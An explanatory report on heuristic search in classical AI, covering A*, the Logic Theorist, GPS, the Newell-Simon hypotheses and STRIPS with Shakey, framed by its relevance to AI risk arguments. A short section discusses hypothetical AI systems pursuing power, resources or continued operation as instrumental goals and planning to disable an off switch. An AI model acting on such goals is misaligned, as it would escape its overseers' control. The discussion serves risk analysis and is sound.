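# Heuristic search in classical AI and its influence on arguments about AI risk

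## What search means and the five questions asked of each case

Heuristic search is a method by which a computer solves problems by generating candidate solutions and testing them, using knowledge of the problem to decide which to try first. Researchers wrote the first such programs in the 1950s, and in 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, proposed that intelligent systems in general solve problems this way. Early writing on the dangers of advanced AI often imagined a future machine as a very powerful search over possible outcomes. Most AI systems today are neural networks that acquired their abilities in training, and researchers disagree about how much these networks search, if at all.

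### States, operators and goals

The eight-puzzle is a common first example. It is a three-by-three tray that holds eight numbered tiles and one gap. A tile next to the gap can slide into it, and the player has to turn a scrambled tray into a given pattern:

```
start      goal
7 2 4      _ 1 2
5 _ 6      3 4 5
8 3 1      6 7 8
```

Every arrangement of the tiles is a state. An operator is an action that turns one state into another, here by sliding a tile. The player has four possible slides when the gap is in the middle, three when it is at an edge and two when it is in a corner. States and operators together make up the problem space. A goal test decides whether a state counts as a solution, in this puzzle only by comparing it with the right-hand pattern. A generator is a procedure that produces new candidates, for instance by applying every available operator to a state already reached.

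In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon reduce a problem to a test and a generator, so that solving it means generating something that passes the test. But a good test does not give you a good generator. Any beginner at chess can recognise checkmate, but that ability is little help in finding the moves that force it.

A problem space also leaves out some actions that are possible in the real world. In *Solving Problems by Searching*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig point out that the usual description of the eight-puzzle has no operator for shaking the tray when a tile sticks, or for prying the tiles out with a knife and putting them back in order. A program that searches this space will never use the knife, however fast it runs, because no sequence of its operators pries out a tile.

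### Why blind search fails

A blind search uses only the starting state, the operators and the goal test. It might try every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on until one passes the goal test. If each state has b possible moves, there are b sequences of one move, b² of two and b^d of d moves. These sequences form a tree, with the starting state at the root and b^d leaves at depth d.

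A blind search cannot avoid this by trying states in a different order. Korf (1985) gives a short proof in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*. If a blind search examined fewer than b^d states at depth d, it would miss at least one, and because it has no information about where the solution lies, the missed state might be the solution.

A random eight-puzzle takes about 22 moves to solve, with about three choices at each move, so the bottom layer of the search tree has about 3^22, or 31 billion, states. A computer checking a million states per second would need nearly nine hours to go through them, and more than three days for a puzzle that needed two more moves. With ten choices per move, a computer ten times as fast could search only one move deeper in the same time. Russell and Norvig calculate that, at a million states per second, such a search would take 13 days to reach depth 12 and 350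 years to reach depth 16.

The eight-puzzle is easier to search than those 31 billion sequences suggest, because most of them lead back to boards the program has already reached. Only 181,440 different boards are reachable, and a program that keeps a record of the boards it has reached can visit them all. The fifteen-puzzle, the same game on a four-by-four tray, has about ten trillion reachable boards.

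Cutting the number of choices helps far more than speed does. If the program could use some piece of knowledge to ignore half the options at every step, b would fall from 3 to 1.5, and the 31 billion leaves would shrink to about 7,500.

### Best-first search and A*

A heuristic is knowledge that guides a search towards promising candidates without guaranteeing success. One heuristic for the eight-puzzle counts the tiles that are out of place, which gives 8 for the starting board above. A better one adds up how many squares each tile is from its proper position, counting along rows and columns, which gives 18. The shortest solution takes 26 moves, so both estimates are too low. Neither heuristic can ever give an estimate that is too high, because each move shifts one tile by one square and every misplaced tile has to travel at least the distance to its proper position.

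Best-first search puts such estimates to use. The program keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored further, and it always continues from the one that looks best. The classic version is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, developed at the Stanford Research Institute. A* ranks each state n by

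f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. Their sum estimates the total cost of the best solution through n. In the paper's illustration, the states are cities, g is the distance driven so far, and h is the straight-line distance to the destination.

On the board above, four moves are possible. Moving tile 3, 5 or 6 into the gap brings that tile one square closer to its place, so g rises to 1, h falls to 17 and f stays at 18. Moving tile 2 takes it one square further away, so h rises to 19 and f to 20. A* explores the three better moves first. It will still return to the fourth, because the shortest solution takes 26 moves and A* cannot rule out any state with f below 26.

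Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that if h never overestimates the remaining cost, the solution A* returns has the lowest possible cost. Any lower-cost route would pass through some state still on the list, and that state would have a lower f than the finished solution, so A* would have picked it first. If h is zero everywhere, the guarantee still holds, but A* has no knowledge to guide it and works outwards from the start in order of cost, as a blind search does.

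Russell and Norvig measured how much the two heuristics reduce search on 1,200 random eight-puzzles. A lecture slide with the same results, *Effective Branching Factor*, lists the averages for puzzles with twelve-move solutions: 364,404 states for a blind search, 227 for A* with the count of misplaced tiles, and 73 for A* with the sum of distances. The slide also gives an effective b for each total, which is the number of choices per step that would produce that many states in an evenly branching tree twelve moves deep. It is 2.78 for the blind search, 1.42 with misplaced tiles, and 1.24 with the sum of distances.

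Even so, the explosion is "only postponed", as Newell and Simon put it. When Korf ran A* with the distance heuristic on a hundred random fifteen-puzzles, it ran out of memory after storing about 30,000 states and solved none of them. A variant that starts over repeatedly with a rising limit on f, and so has to remember only its current path, solved all hundred, but it was slow. Reinefeld and Marsland (1991) put its average at 363 million expanded states per puzzle. Korf, Reid and Edelkamp (2001), in *Time complexity of iterative-deepening-A*, showed that for this variant a heuristic doesn't change the tree's long-run growth rate and instead has the effect of bringing the goal a fixed number of moves nearer. The "smaller b" therefore fairly describes the savings measured on puzzles of a given size, but it is a poor guide to the savings on much deeper ones.

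### A narrow and a loose sense of the word

In the narrow sense, a system searches when it produces several candidate solutions or plans, evaluates them, and keeps the best or the first that is good enough. In the loose sense, any process that arrives at a solution is a search. This report uses the narrow sense unless otherwise noted.

Newell and Simon give a borderline case, solving AX + B = CX + D. A program could try numbers for X until one fits, or it could subtract CX and B from both sides and divide by A − C. They count the second method as search, since it generates one expression after another until one has the required form, but they admit that it looks like an "unusual, even pathological" example, because b equals one, meaning there is only one option at each step. By the narrow definition, only the program that guesses numbers is searching, a reminder that more search does not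 mean more intelligence. Newell and Simon drew the same conclusion from chess, where programs of the 1970s examined up to a million branches and grandmasters seldom more than a hundred.

AI safety researchers also use the word "search" in different senses. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, johnswentworth (2022) reports that colleagues discussing search had "radically different pictures" of it. Many imagined a process that generates complete plans and discards the bad ones. johnswentworth argues that people planning a trip to the grocery store instead notice that free time is scarce and shops are plentiful, find a gap in the calendar, and then pick whichever shop is close. The post therefore defines general-purpose search as anything that can take a goal from a fairly broad range and return a plan. One commenter, TurnTrout, would rather call that planning. Another, Oliver Sourbut, objected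 that the definition seems to include matrix inversion, a fixed calculation that yields the best fit to a set of data without weighing any alternative. Sourbut's objection is a good one if the definition is meant to describe what happens inside a machine, because a definition based on inputs and outputs doesn't distinguish comparing plans from applying a formula.

People can also confuse a search that produces a system with a search that the system performs. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, note that most people accept A* as search but disagree about natural selection and gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers a little at a time. *Supplement to Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard* describes many training techniques as a local search that tries small changes to a model, keeps one that performs better, and repeats.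 This search for a network may end before the network is put to use, and it can produce a network that never compares two options itself.

Two researchers can thus agree on every step a chess network computes and still disagree about whether it searches. Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, doubts that looking for search inside networks is worth the effort, partly because no accepted definition covers every variant and a narrow one may exclude the kind a network uses.

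### Why the matter bears on AI risk

Much writing on AI risk pictures a machine that compares possible futures and picks the one that best meets its goal, as in the well-known thought experiments about wishes and paperclips. Two features of search make this picture persuasive. First, a search ranks candidates only by its own measure, so a route-finder that counts only kilometres will send lorries past a school to save a hundred metres. Second, some steps are useful for almost any goal. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a long journey, which nearly always requires booking a flight and getting to the airport, wherever the traveller is going. Money, computing power and continued operation might be similarly useful to a machine that plans on a large scale. Ngo (2020) observes in *AGI safety from first principles* that most of the debate has been about the possibility that AIs would pursue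 power as a means to other ends. Hudson notes a more hopeful possibility, that if a network does contain a search, researchers might be able to find it, read off its goal and perhaps replace that goal.

### Five questions

How well search describes a system depends on how the system works inside, and behaviour can be a poor guide to that. For example, two programs for the eight-puzzle can reach the goal from the same board in the same number of moves, even though one runs A* and the other looks up the best tile to slide next in a table with an entry for each of the 181,440 reachable boards. Russell and Norvig call a program of the second type a reflex agent. Ngo proposes six traits for judging how goal-directed an AI is, including self-awareness, planning and flexibility. The five questions here focus more on mechanism, and four of them have different answers for the two programs.

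1. Does the system generate and compare candidates at run time, that is, while the finished system is working on a task? A* does. The table does not, although whoever filled it in probably had to search.

2. Is its goal or test separate from the rest of it? In A* the target pattern sits in one place, where a reader of the code can point to it. The table has no such place. An outsider could work out its goal only by following the moves to see where they end.

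3. Does it have a model that predicts outcomes? A* computes the board that each slide would produce before any tile moves. The table contains no predictions, only instructions. A system with a model can discover a plan that nobody has ever tried or shown to it, and this is much of what makes the imagined machines alarming.

4. How much of the world do its candidates range over? Here the two programs are alike, since both deal in positions of tiles and nothing more. Extra computing power would not lead either of them to a plan for disabling its off switch. A system whose candidates include emails, purchases or computer code has a far larger space to work in.

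5. Can someone give it a new goal without retraining or rebuilding it? NicholasKees and janus call a search with this property retargetable. With A* the user types in a different target pattern, the program measures its distances from there, and everything else stays the same. The owner of the table would have to fill in a new one.

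## The Logic Theorist, the General Problem Solver and the 1976 hypothesis

Newell and Simon had been writing search programs for about twenty years when they proposed their hypothesis. The first was the Logic Theorist, which they created in 1955 and 1956 with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation. Some historians regard it as the first AI program. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic.

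### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

*Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) traces the Logic Theorist to a chess program that Newell began after hearing a talk in 1954. In October 1955 the group turned to geometry, and soon afterwards to symbolic logic, which did not require a program to handle diagrams. In January 1956 Simon told a class that he and Newell had invented "a thinking machine" over Christmas. No computer could run it yet, so the group tested it by hand, with Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students acting as its parts. The program first produced a proof on a computer in August 1956.

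The formulas in this part of *Principia* consist of variables joined by "not" (~), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (⊃). The program started from the formula it had to prove and worked backwards, using three methods:

- Substitution looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the target formula when the program replaces its variables with other expressions.
- Detachment looks for a known result of the form A ⊃ B whose right half, B, matches the target. The program then has to prove only A.
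- Chaining applies when the target has the form A ⊃ C. The program looks for a known result A ⊃ B, which leaves B ⊃ C to prove, or for a known B ⊃ C, which leaves A ⊃ B.

Substitution finishes a problem, while detachment and chaining replace it with a new one. Theorem 2.55, which states that if p is false, then if p or q is true, q is true, needs one step of each kind. *Principia* defines A ⊃ B as ~A ∨ B, so the program can switch between the two forms:

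```
to prove      ~p ⊃ ((p ∨ q) ⊃ q)
rewritten     ~~p ∨ (~(p ∨ q) ∨ q)
axiom         (A ∨ (B ∨ C)) ⊃ (B ∨ (A ∨ C))
left to prove ~(p ∨ q) ∨ (~~p ∨ q)
rewritten     (p ∨ q) ⊃ (~p ⊃ q)      (theorem 2.53)
```

The rewritten target matches the right half of the axiom, so by detachment the program has to prove only the left half. The left half is theorem 2.53 in another form, and substitution completes the proof.

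The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove, considering only formulas whose proof would complete the proof of that theorem. If a program instead derived everything that follows from the axioms until the theorem appeared, nearly all of its work would be irrelevant. Newell and Simon's 1956 RAND report, *The Logic Theory Machine*, contrasts heuristic methods like the Logic Theorist's with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily ran. The disadvantage of the heuristic approach was that the program could fail to prove a theorem that had a proof.

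In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon reported that the Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the relevant chapter. Moews has now run the version published in 1956, a listing of roughly 300 instructions that had probably never run on a machine, and it proved 40. The two versions differ slightly, and Moews had to repair the older one first because its substitution routine sometimes tried to replace a variable with an expression containing that variable and then never stopped. In both experiments the program could use every earlier theorem, including those it had failed to prove. Even so, the 40 proofs are impressive because they took so little searching, with Moews's copy taking on no new subproblems after about fifty substitution attempts.

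One of the theorems the Logic Theorist failed to prove was 2.13, p ∨ ~~~p. It follows easily from two earlier theorems, p ∨ ~p and ~p ⊃ ~~~p, but only if a program can chain through an "or". The Logic Theorist could chain only through "if … then", so a longer run would not have helped.

The program's best-known success, a proof of theorem 2.85, lies outside the 52. The proof was shorter and more direct than the one in *Principia*, and Russell "responded with delight" when Simon showed it to him. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the three men wrote up the result with the Logic Theorist as a co-author, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was unwilling to publish it.

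### Means-ends analysis

The group also meant the program as a theory of human thought. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) required such a theory to predict how a person would perform on a given task and to specify the processes behind the performance. The group therefore observed people proving theorems, and found them using a method that the Logic Theorist lacked, called means-ends analysis. It became the core of their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described at the end of that year.

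Shrager, Pitman and Golec (2026), in *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming*, reprint a summary of the method that Simon published in 1963. It comes to four steps:

1. Compare the present state with the desired state and find a difference.
2. Find an operator relevant to that difference.
3. If the operator can act on the present state, apply it and begin again from the result.
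4. If it cannot, describe a state on which it could act, make that state a subgoal, and use the same procedure to reach it.

The Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles GPS could solve, shows the steps at work. Three discs of different sizes sit on peg A, the largest at the bottom, and the player has to bring them all to peg C. Only one disc may move at a time, and no disc may rest on a smaller one. Suppose the program always deals first with the largest disc that is out of place. The first difference is then that the large disc is on A instead of C, and the relevant operator is to move it there. The operator cannot act yet, because the other two discs are in the way, so the program sets up a subgoal of getting both of them onto B. The largest difference from that subgoal is the position of the medium disc, which cannot move either, because the small one is on top of it. This produces a second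 subgoal inside the first:

```
goal: all discs on C
   subgoal: clear the way for the large disc
      subgoal: clear the way for the medium disc
         1. small   A to C
      2. medium  A to B
      3. small   C to B
   4. large   A to C
   subgoal: clear the way for the medium disc
      5. small   B to A
   6. medium  B to C
   7. small   A to C
```

From the starting position, the rules allow more than a thousand sequences of seven moves, and only this one solves the puzzle. The program finds it without trying any of the others, largely because somebody supplied the rule that the largest disc comes first. A program that began with the smallest disc would need eleven moves, because it would put that disc on C, take it off again to make room for the medium one, and later clear both away for the large one.

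The General Problem Solver separated the general method from the facts about a task. The same program could work on logic problems or puzzles if it was given a description of the states, the operators and the differences each operator could reduce. It didn't scale to larger problems, because the number of combinations still grew too quickly.

Simon also tried means-ends analysis on programming. The Heuristic Compiler, which he wrote in 1961, compared what a piece of code did with what it was supposed to do and looked for an instruction that would reduce the difference. The part of the program that worked this way had only two operators, one for loading a value and one for replacing a value. Shrager and colleagues got the program running again and reproduced Simon's published examples, but at first it failed on one of them. It had two descriptions of the routine it was supposed to write, chose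 the one it couldn't use, and stopped, because it had no way to go back and try the other. Means-ends analysis can make a search much smaller, but a program that relies on it alone will fail whenever its first choice is a bad one. In 1984 Simon judged programs that wrote code by heuristic search to be "almost toy systems".

### The five questions

The Logic Theorist and GPS both search in the narrow sense. While working on a task, they generate subproblems or new states, test them, and keep the first line of work that succeeds. Both also keep the goal separate from the method. The Logic Theorist's goal is the formula the user supplies, so the user can change the goal by supplying a different formula, with no other change to the program. GPS is more flexible because it can take on a new kind of problem once someone describes the states and operators.

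The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver had perfect models of what would happen, because there was no outside world that might behave differently. When a program replaces one formula with another according to a rule, the formula it computes is the outcome. The Logic Theorist, the first AI program, already had several of the features that make a powerful search look dangerous, including a replaceable goal and the ability to find a solution that its makers had not thought of. It was harmless because it searched only formulas in a small part of logic.

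### The two hypotheses

Newell and Simon used their 1975 Turing Award lecture to state what they thought two decades of work on such programs had shown. The lecture, published in 1976, contains two hypotheses, and later authors often quote only the first.

The first concerns physical symbol systems. A symbol here is a physical pattern, such as a pattern of charges in a computer's memory, that can be part of a larger expression. A physical symbol system contains expressions and the processes that create, change, copy and destroy them. An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. The system can also *interpret* an expression that designates a process, which means carrying out that process, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

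The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, a short general statement of what kind of cause scientists should look for. They had no proof of it and wrote that it could be false.

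The second, the heuristic search hypothesis, is that symbol systems represent solutions as symbol structures and solve problems by search, generating structures and progressively modifying them until one is a solution. "Search" is meant loosely here, because a system that only ever modifies a single structure also counts as searching.

The lecture's definition of a problem as a test plus a generator also resolves a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, which is how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is, since they would not recognise it when they found it. Plato's answer was that the soul remembers it from an earlier existence. On Newell and Simon's account, a person can recognise the answer when it is generated because they can have a test for it beforehand.

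Newell and Simon treat solving the equation AX + B = CX + D as a borderline case of search. It shows how a good generator can do the checking otherwise left to the test. To solve 5X + 3 = 2X + 15, the program compares each expression with the form the solution must have, "X = a number", and removes whatever doesn't fit. It subtracts 2X from both sides to get 3X + 3 = 15, then subtracts 3 to get 3X = 12, and finally divides by 3 to get X = 4. This is means-ends analysis in which each operator can be applied immediately.

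Two kinds of information guide the program. The first is a rule for all equations of this type, which is that the program must do the same thing to both sides so that the answer doesn't change. The second is the set of differences that remain between the current expression and the desired form, which changes at each step. Because the program uses both, it never has more than one option to consider.

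### Scarce computing and intelligence without much search

Newell and Simon argued that symbol systems search out of necessity, because their computing resources are scarce relative to the difficulty of their problems. They set aside the idea of a machine that explores every branch of an exponentially growing tree at once, because no real person or computer can do that. With limited resources, the important decision is what to try next.

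Knowledge can only help with this decision if the problem has some structure. If solutions were scattered at random through the problem space, no system could search for them more intelligently than another. On this view, intelligence consists of detecting and using order in the problem space, so "amount of search is not a measure of the amount of intelligence being exhibited". A system needs extensive search only when it lacks the knowledge to go straight to the answer.

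Newell and Simon called best-first search and means-ends analysis "weak methods" because they only slow the growth of the search tree. These methods need little knowledge of the task, so they work on many kinds of problem. A strong method uses the structure of a particular kind of problem to avoid branching altogether. The lecture's example is linear programming, which finds the best value of a quantity under constraints that are all straight-line relations. It may take a lot of calculation, but every step leads towards the solution. No one had found such structure in scheduling or theorem proving, so those problems still required weak methods.

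The lecture has a section on intelligence without much search. A program can search less by reusing what it has already learned. A chess program of the 1970s that discovered a weakness in one position would typically rediscover it in dozens of similar ones. A program that could trace the weakness to the move that caused it could expect the same problem wherever that move had occurred.

Another way to reduce search is recognition. Studies of chess masters suggested that much of their skill lies in a large store of familiar patterns, each linked to a suitable response. Newell and Simon estimated that master-level play requires something like 50,000 patterns. A rare pattern can carry so much information about what to do that recognising it replaces the search. They added that experience with such programs was still extremely limited, and that only experiment could settle how far recognition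 could replace search in any given field. Their estimate anticipates the later chess networks that play without a search procedure.

A better description of the problem can also remove the need for search. One example is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, whose remaining 62 squares must be covered with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. A program could try every arrangement and eventually find that none works. But the two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Newell and Simon conceded that this may only move the search elsewhere, because somebody still has to find the right description, and they knew of no good account of how that happens.

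Newell and Simon's view of search made them doubtful about brute-force chess. Nothing in theory ruled it out, but they thought the results so far made it much less promising than it had once seemed. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining about 200 million positions per second. They had underestimated what fast hardware could do, although Deep Blue also relied on considerable chess knowledge to evaluate positions. The result is compatible with their more basic claim, since a machine that needs millions of positions to match a person who examines perhaps a hundred is using search in place of knowledge it lacks.

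### The evidence and its limits

As evidence that symbol systems were sufficient for intelligence, Newell and Simon cited the scores of programs that researchers had built by 1975 for puzzles, games, scheduling, language and vision. Few worked at an expert level, and the best known of those were Arthur Samuel's draughts program and DENDRAL, a chemistry program. Programs that had to see, hear or move in real space performed far below humans. The programs showed that symbol systems could do many things that seem to require intelligence, but the conclusion that a large enough system could do everything that seems to require intelligence was an extrapolation.

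Newell and Simon relied on psychology to support the claim that intelligence requires symbols. Researchers asked people to solve problems while thinking aloud, recorded what they said, and wrote programs that went through similar steps. The match between people and programs was evidence for the claim, but weaker than it looks, because many of the mechanisms in GPS came from these same recordings. Thinking aloud also captures only the steps that a person can put into words. If a chess master sees a good move immediately, the recording may contain the move but not how the master found it.

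Later psychologists kept the framework and added to it. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, regarded means-ends problem solving as a general description of human thought, but argued that it could not explain why people vary in how they solve a problem or why they improve with practice. To account for both, Anderson's theory gives each rule a strength. Soar, a general agent built on problem spaces, was another attempt to extend the framework. The planner STRIPS applied means-ends analysis to robotics.

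Newell and Simon's remaining argument was that nobody had a rival theory. Behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, the main alternatives they considered, were too vague to build a working program from. This was reasonable in 1975, but the argument would lose its force as soon as a competitor appeared.

### Neural networks and the symbol hypothesis

The neural network is the competitor to the symbol system. Large language models, which are networks trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text, now write programs and prove theorems, though nobody designed them as symbol systems. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) notes that they represent information as vectors, or lists of numbers, and that neither their architecture nor their training explicitly encourages symbols.

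Some researchers conclude that the hypothesis was wrong. The survey *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) describes a shift towards seeing intelligence as emerging from neural computation instead of from a system of discrete symbols. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, make a more limited argument. Defenders of symbols had long pointed out that people can freely recombine what they know, so anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". Traditional neural networks could not do this reliably, which seemed to show that the mind must work with symbols. Modern networks are far better at it. Even with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 67 per cent of the sentences it produced had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training data.

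Neither the networks nor people are perfectly systematic. A change in spelling or capitalisation can alter what the networks do, and both people and language models, for instance, make more mistakes about the logic of an argument when knowledge of the world interferes. A larger difference is that language models learn from trillions of words, while people learn from perhaps 10 to 100 million. Griffiths and colleagues thus remove one of the main reasons for believing that human thought is symbolic, but they don't show that it isn't.

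They also keep a role for symbols. Language, logic and computer code are symbolic systems, and neural networks acquire their abilities by training on what those systems produce. A grammar may therefore correctly describe the problem a speaker or a network has to solve, even if neither solves it by applying grammatical rules. On this view, neural networks bypass the hypothesis because symbols describe the task, while a different mechanism performs it.

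There is also an argument that neural networks fulfil the hypothesis. Keller and Eisenmann report that researchers have found intermediate symbolic representations inside language models that emerged during training. Griffiths and colleagues add that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can use information at one place in a text to direct attention to another, much as a symbolic program uses an address to find something in memory. Newell and Simon predicted that any generally intelligent system would prove on analysis to be a symbol system, so symbols that nobody programmed in would be striking evidence for their hypothesis.

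It is hard to decide what should count as support for the hypothesis. Every language model runs on a digital computer, which is a symbol system, but if that were enough, the hypothesis could never fail. Newell and Simon meant more than this, since they described it as a specific claim about how an intelligent machine is organised. Griffiths and colleagues expect networks to fall somewhere between simply implementing a traditional symbol system and having nothing resembling one, and they look to studies of the networks' internal workings for an answer.

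In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised an objection called the symbol grounding problem. He compared a pure symbol system to a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese, in which someone who knows no Chinese can follow the definitions from word to word forever without learning what any of the words refers to. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) extends this objection to AI systems whose representations connect only with one another, while *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models circumvent the problem. Newell and Simon's definition of designation requires a link between symbol and object but leaves open how a system acquires one. The objection is hard to apply as a limit on what machines can do, though, because the Logic Theorist proved its theorems without any access to a world outside its formulas.

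The heuristic search hypothesis needs separate evidence, because a network that represents a problem in symbols might still recognise the answer at once, as a chess master recognises a move, without generating alternatives to test.

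## STRIPS and the robot Shakey

The General Problem Solver worked on puzzles, in which a move does exactly what the rules say and nothing else happens. Planning for a robot in a building requires many more facts, and the robot's actions sometimes fail. Between 1966 and 1972, a group at the Stanford Research Institute built such a robot, a cart about the size of a small refrigerator with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors. The camera shook so much when the cart moved that the group named the robot Shakey. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented Shakey's planning program, STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), as a combination of means-ends analysis and automatic theorem proving.

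### Fetching a box

STRIPS describes a state as a list of statements in logic, which Fikes and Nilsson call a world model. The goal is also a logical formula, and a state satisfies it if a theorem prover can derive the formula from the world model. Each operator has preconditions that must be true before the robot can act, a delete list of statements that the action makes false, and an add list of statements that it makes true.

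A short example comes from Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*. The robot is in room R1, a box is in room R2 next door, and the goal is that some box be in R1. There are two operators:

```
GOTHRU(door, from, to)
  preconditions   INROOM(ROBOT, from), CONNECTS(door, from, to)
  delete          INROOM(ROBOT, anywhere)
  add             INROOM(ROBOT, to)

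PUSHTHRU(object, door, from, to)
  preconditions   INROOM(object, from), INROOM(ROBOT, from),
                  CONNECTS(door, from, to)
  delete          INROOM(ROBOT, anywhere), INROOM(object, anywhere)
  add             INROOM(ROBOT, to), INROOM(object, to)
```

STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the starting model, M0, and fails. The proof would succeed if the model contained INROOM(BOX1, R1), so the program looks for an operator with a statement of that form on its add list and finds PUSHTHRU. The preconditions of PUSHTHRU become a subgoal. The box is in R2 and door D1 leads from there to R1, but the robot is in R1 and needs to be in R2. GOTHRU can move it there, and the preconditions of GOTHRU are already true. STRIPS therefore applies GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) to get model M1, then PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1) to get M2, and proves the goal from M2.

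```
M0                     M1                     M2
INROOM(ROBOT, R1)      INROOM(ROBOT, R2)      INROOM(ROBOT, R1)
INROOM(BOX1, R2)       INROOM(BOX1, R2)       INROOM(BOX1, R1)
BOX(BOX1)              BOX(BOX1)              BOX(BOX1)
CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2)   CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2)   CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2)
CONNECTS(D2, R2, R3)   CONNECTS(D2, R2, R3)   CONNECTS(D2, R2, R3)
```

Usually more than one operator is relevant, so STRIPS grows a tree of alternatives. It chooses which branch to extend using a heuristic based on factors such as the number of remaining subgoals. In one test, it had to plan how a robot could turn on a light switch that was reachable only from the top of a box. The real Shakey could neither climb boxes nor work switches. The program took 113 seconds, 83 of them in the theorem prover, and generated 21 nodes, 13 of which lay on the path to the solution. Its plan was to go to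 a box, climb onto it, climb off again, push it to the switch, climb back on and turn on the light. The plan included the useless first climb because STRIPS followed one branch deeply before trying others and kept the first plan that worked.

### The frame problem

Only the first two lines of the model change in the box example. A person knows from common sense that the doors stay where they are when a robot drives through one, but a theorem prover can use only what somebody has written down. The frame problem is the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged.

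Shakey's first planner, built by Cordell Green, treated the whole task as one theorem to prove. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain in *STRIPS* that it needed a separate axiom for each relation that an operator did not affect, such as "if an object is at x, it is still at x after the robot goes from y to z". Ten operators and twenty kinds of fact could require nearly two hundred axioms. The program also had to use these axioms at every step, so a ten-step plan might need ten inferences to establish that an untouched box had not moved. Raphael (1970) reports in *Research and Applications* that this method became extremely inefficient in all but the most trivial situations, mainly because of the frame problem.

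STRIPS avoids the problem by assuming that an operator changes only what is on its two lists. It copies all other statements into the next model without proving anything about them. Green's planner had failed on a task in which the robot had to bring three boxes together. STRIPS solved it easily with a four-step plan.

The convention makes the lists hard to write correctly. If two boxes stand side by side, the program may infer from their positions that they are adjacent and store that as a new fact. When the robot pushes one box away, the operator deletes that box's old position but leaves the stored fact, which is now false. Fikes and Nilsson dealt with this by recording which basic facts each inferred fact depended on. In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), they called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and noted that many years passed before anyone gave it a precise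 meaning.

### Goals that interfere

STRIPS chooses an operator because its add list contains something useful, and at that moment it ignores the delete list. This causes trouble when a goal has several parts. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman of MIT, whose work on such failures the anthology *Readings in Planning* (1990) reprints in a chapter on interactions. A robot can move one block at a time, provided that nothing is on top of it, and has to build a tower with A on B and B on C:

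```
start      goal
             A
C            B
A  B         C
```

If the planner deals with "A on B" first, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. But B is then no longer clear, so to achieve "B on C" the robot has to take A off again, which undoes the first part of the goal. Starting with "B on C" is no better. The robot can put B on C at once, but A is then at the bottom of a pile of three, and the robot has to take the pile apart to reach it.

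A planner that achieves each part of the goal in turn without rechecking earlier parts will return a plan that fails. STRIPS rechecks the whole goal, so it can recover by putting A on B a second time, which gives a plan of five moves. The goal can be reached in three by moving C to the table, B onto C, and then A onto B. The first and third moves serve "A on B" and the second serves "B on C", so a planner that finishes one part before starting the other cannot find this solution. Later planners could interleave steps for different parts of a goal.

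### Carrying out a plan

A second program, PLANEX, supervised Shakey while it carried out a plan. For each remaining part of the plan, PLANEX computed which facts had to be true for that part to succeed. In the box example, the push will work if the robot and the box are both in R2 and the door leads to R1. After every action, PLANEX checked these conditions from the end of the plan backwards and resumed from the latest point whose conditions held. If somebody had already moved the box into R1, Shakey would stop. If the push failed and the box was still in R2, Shakey would push again. PLANEX called STRIPS for a new plan only when none of the conditions held.

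PLANEX could also change the details of a plan, because STRIPS replaced particular rooms and boxes with variables before storing the plan. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the design of an experiment that the group later carried out and filmed. Shakey had to block a doorway with a box that stood two rooms away. The plan took it through a "mystery room", where the experimenters had put another box in front of the door it needed. Shakey photographed the obstacle and added it to its model. PLANEX then found that the same plan would work with different doors, and sent the robot through the computer room instead.

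Its next task was to clear the door where it had found the obstacle. STRIPS reused the first four steps of the old plan as if they were a single operator and added one new step. The group called such stored plans macro-operators. Fikes and colleagues measured their effect on a series of five problems. Macro-operators cut the time for the fourth problem from fourteen minutes to under five, but saved only half a minute on the third. The fifth needed eleven steps, and STRIPS could solve it only with macro-operators. In another series the program progressed to a nineteen-step plan for collecting three boxes from three rooms.

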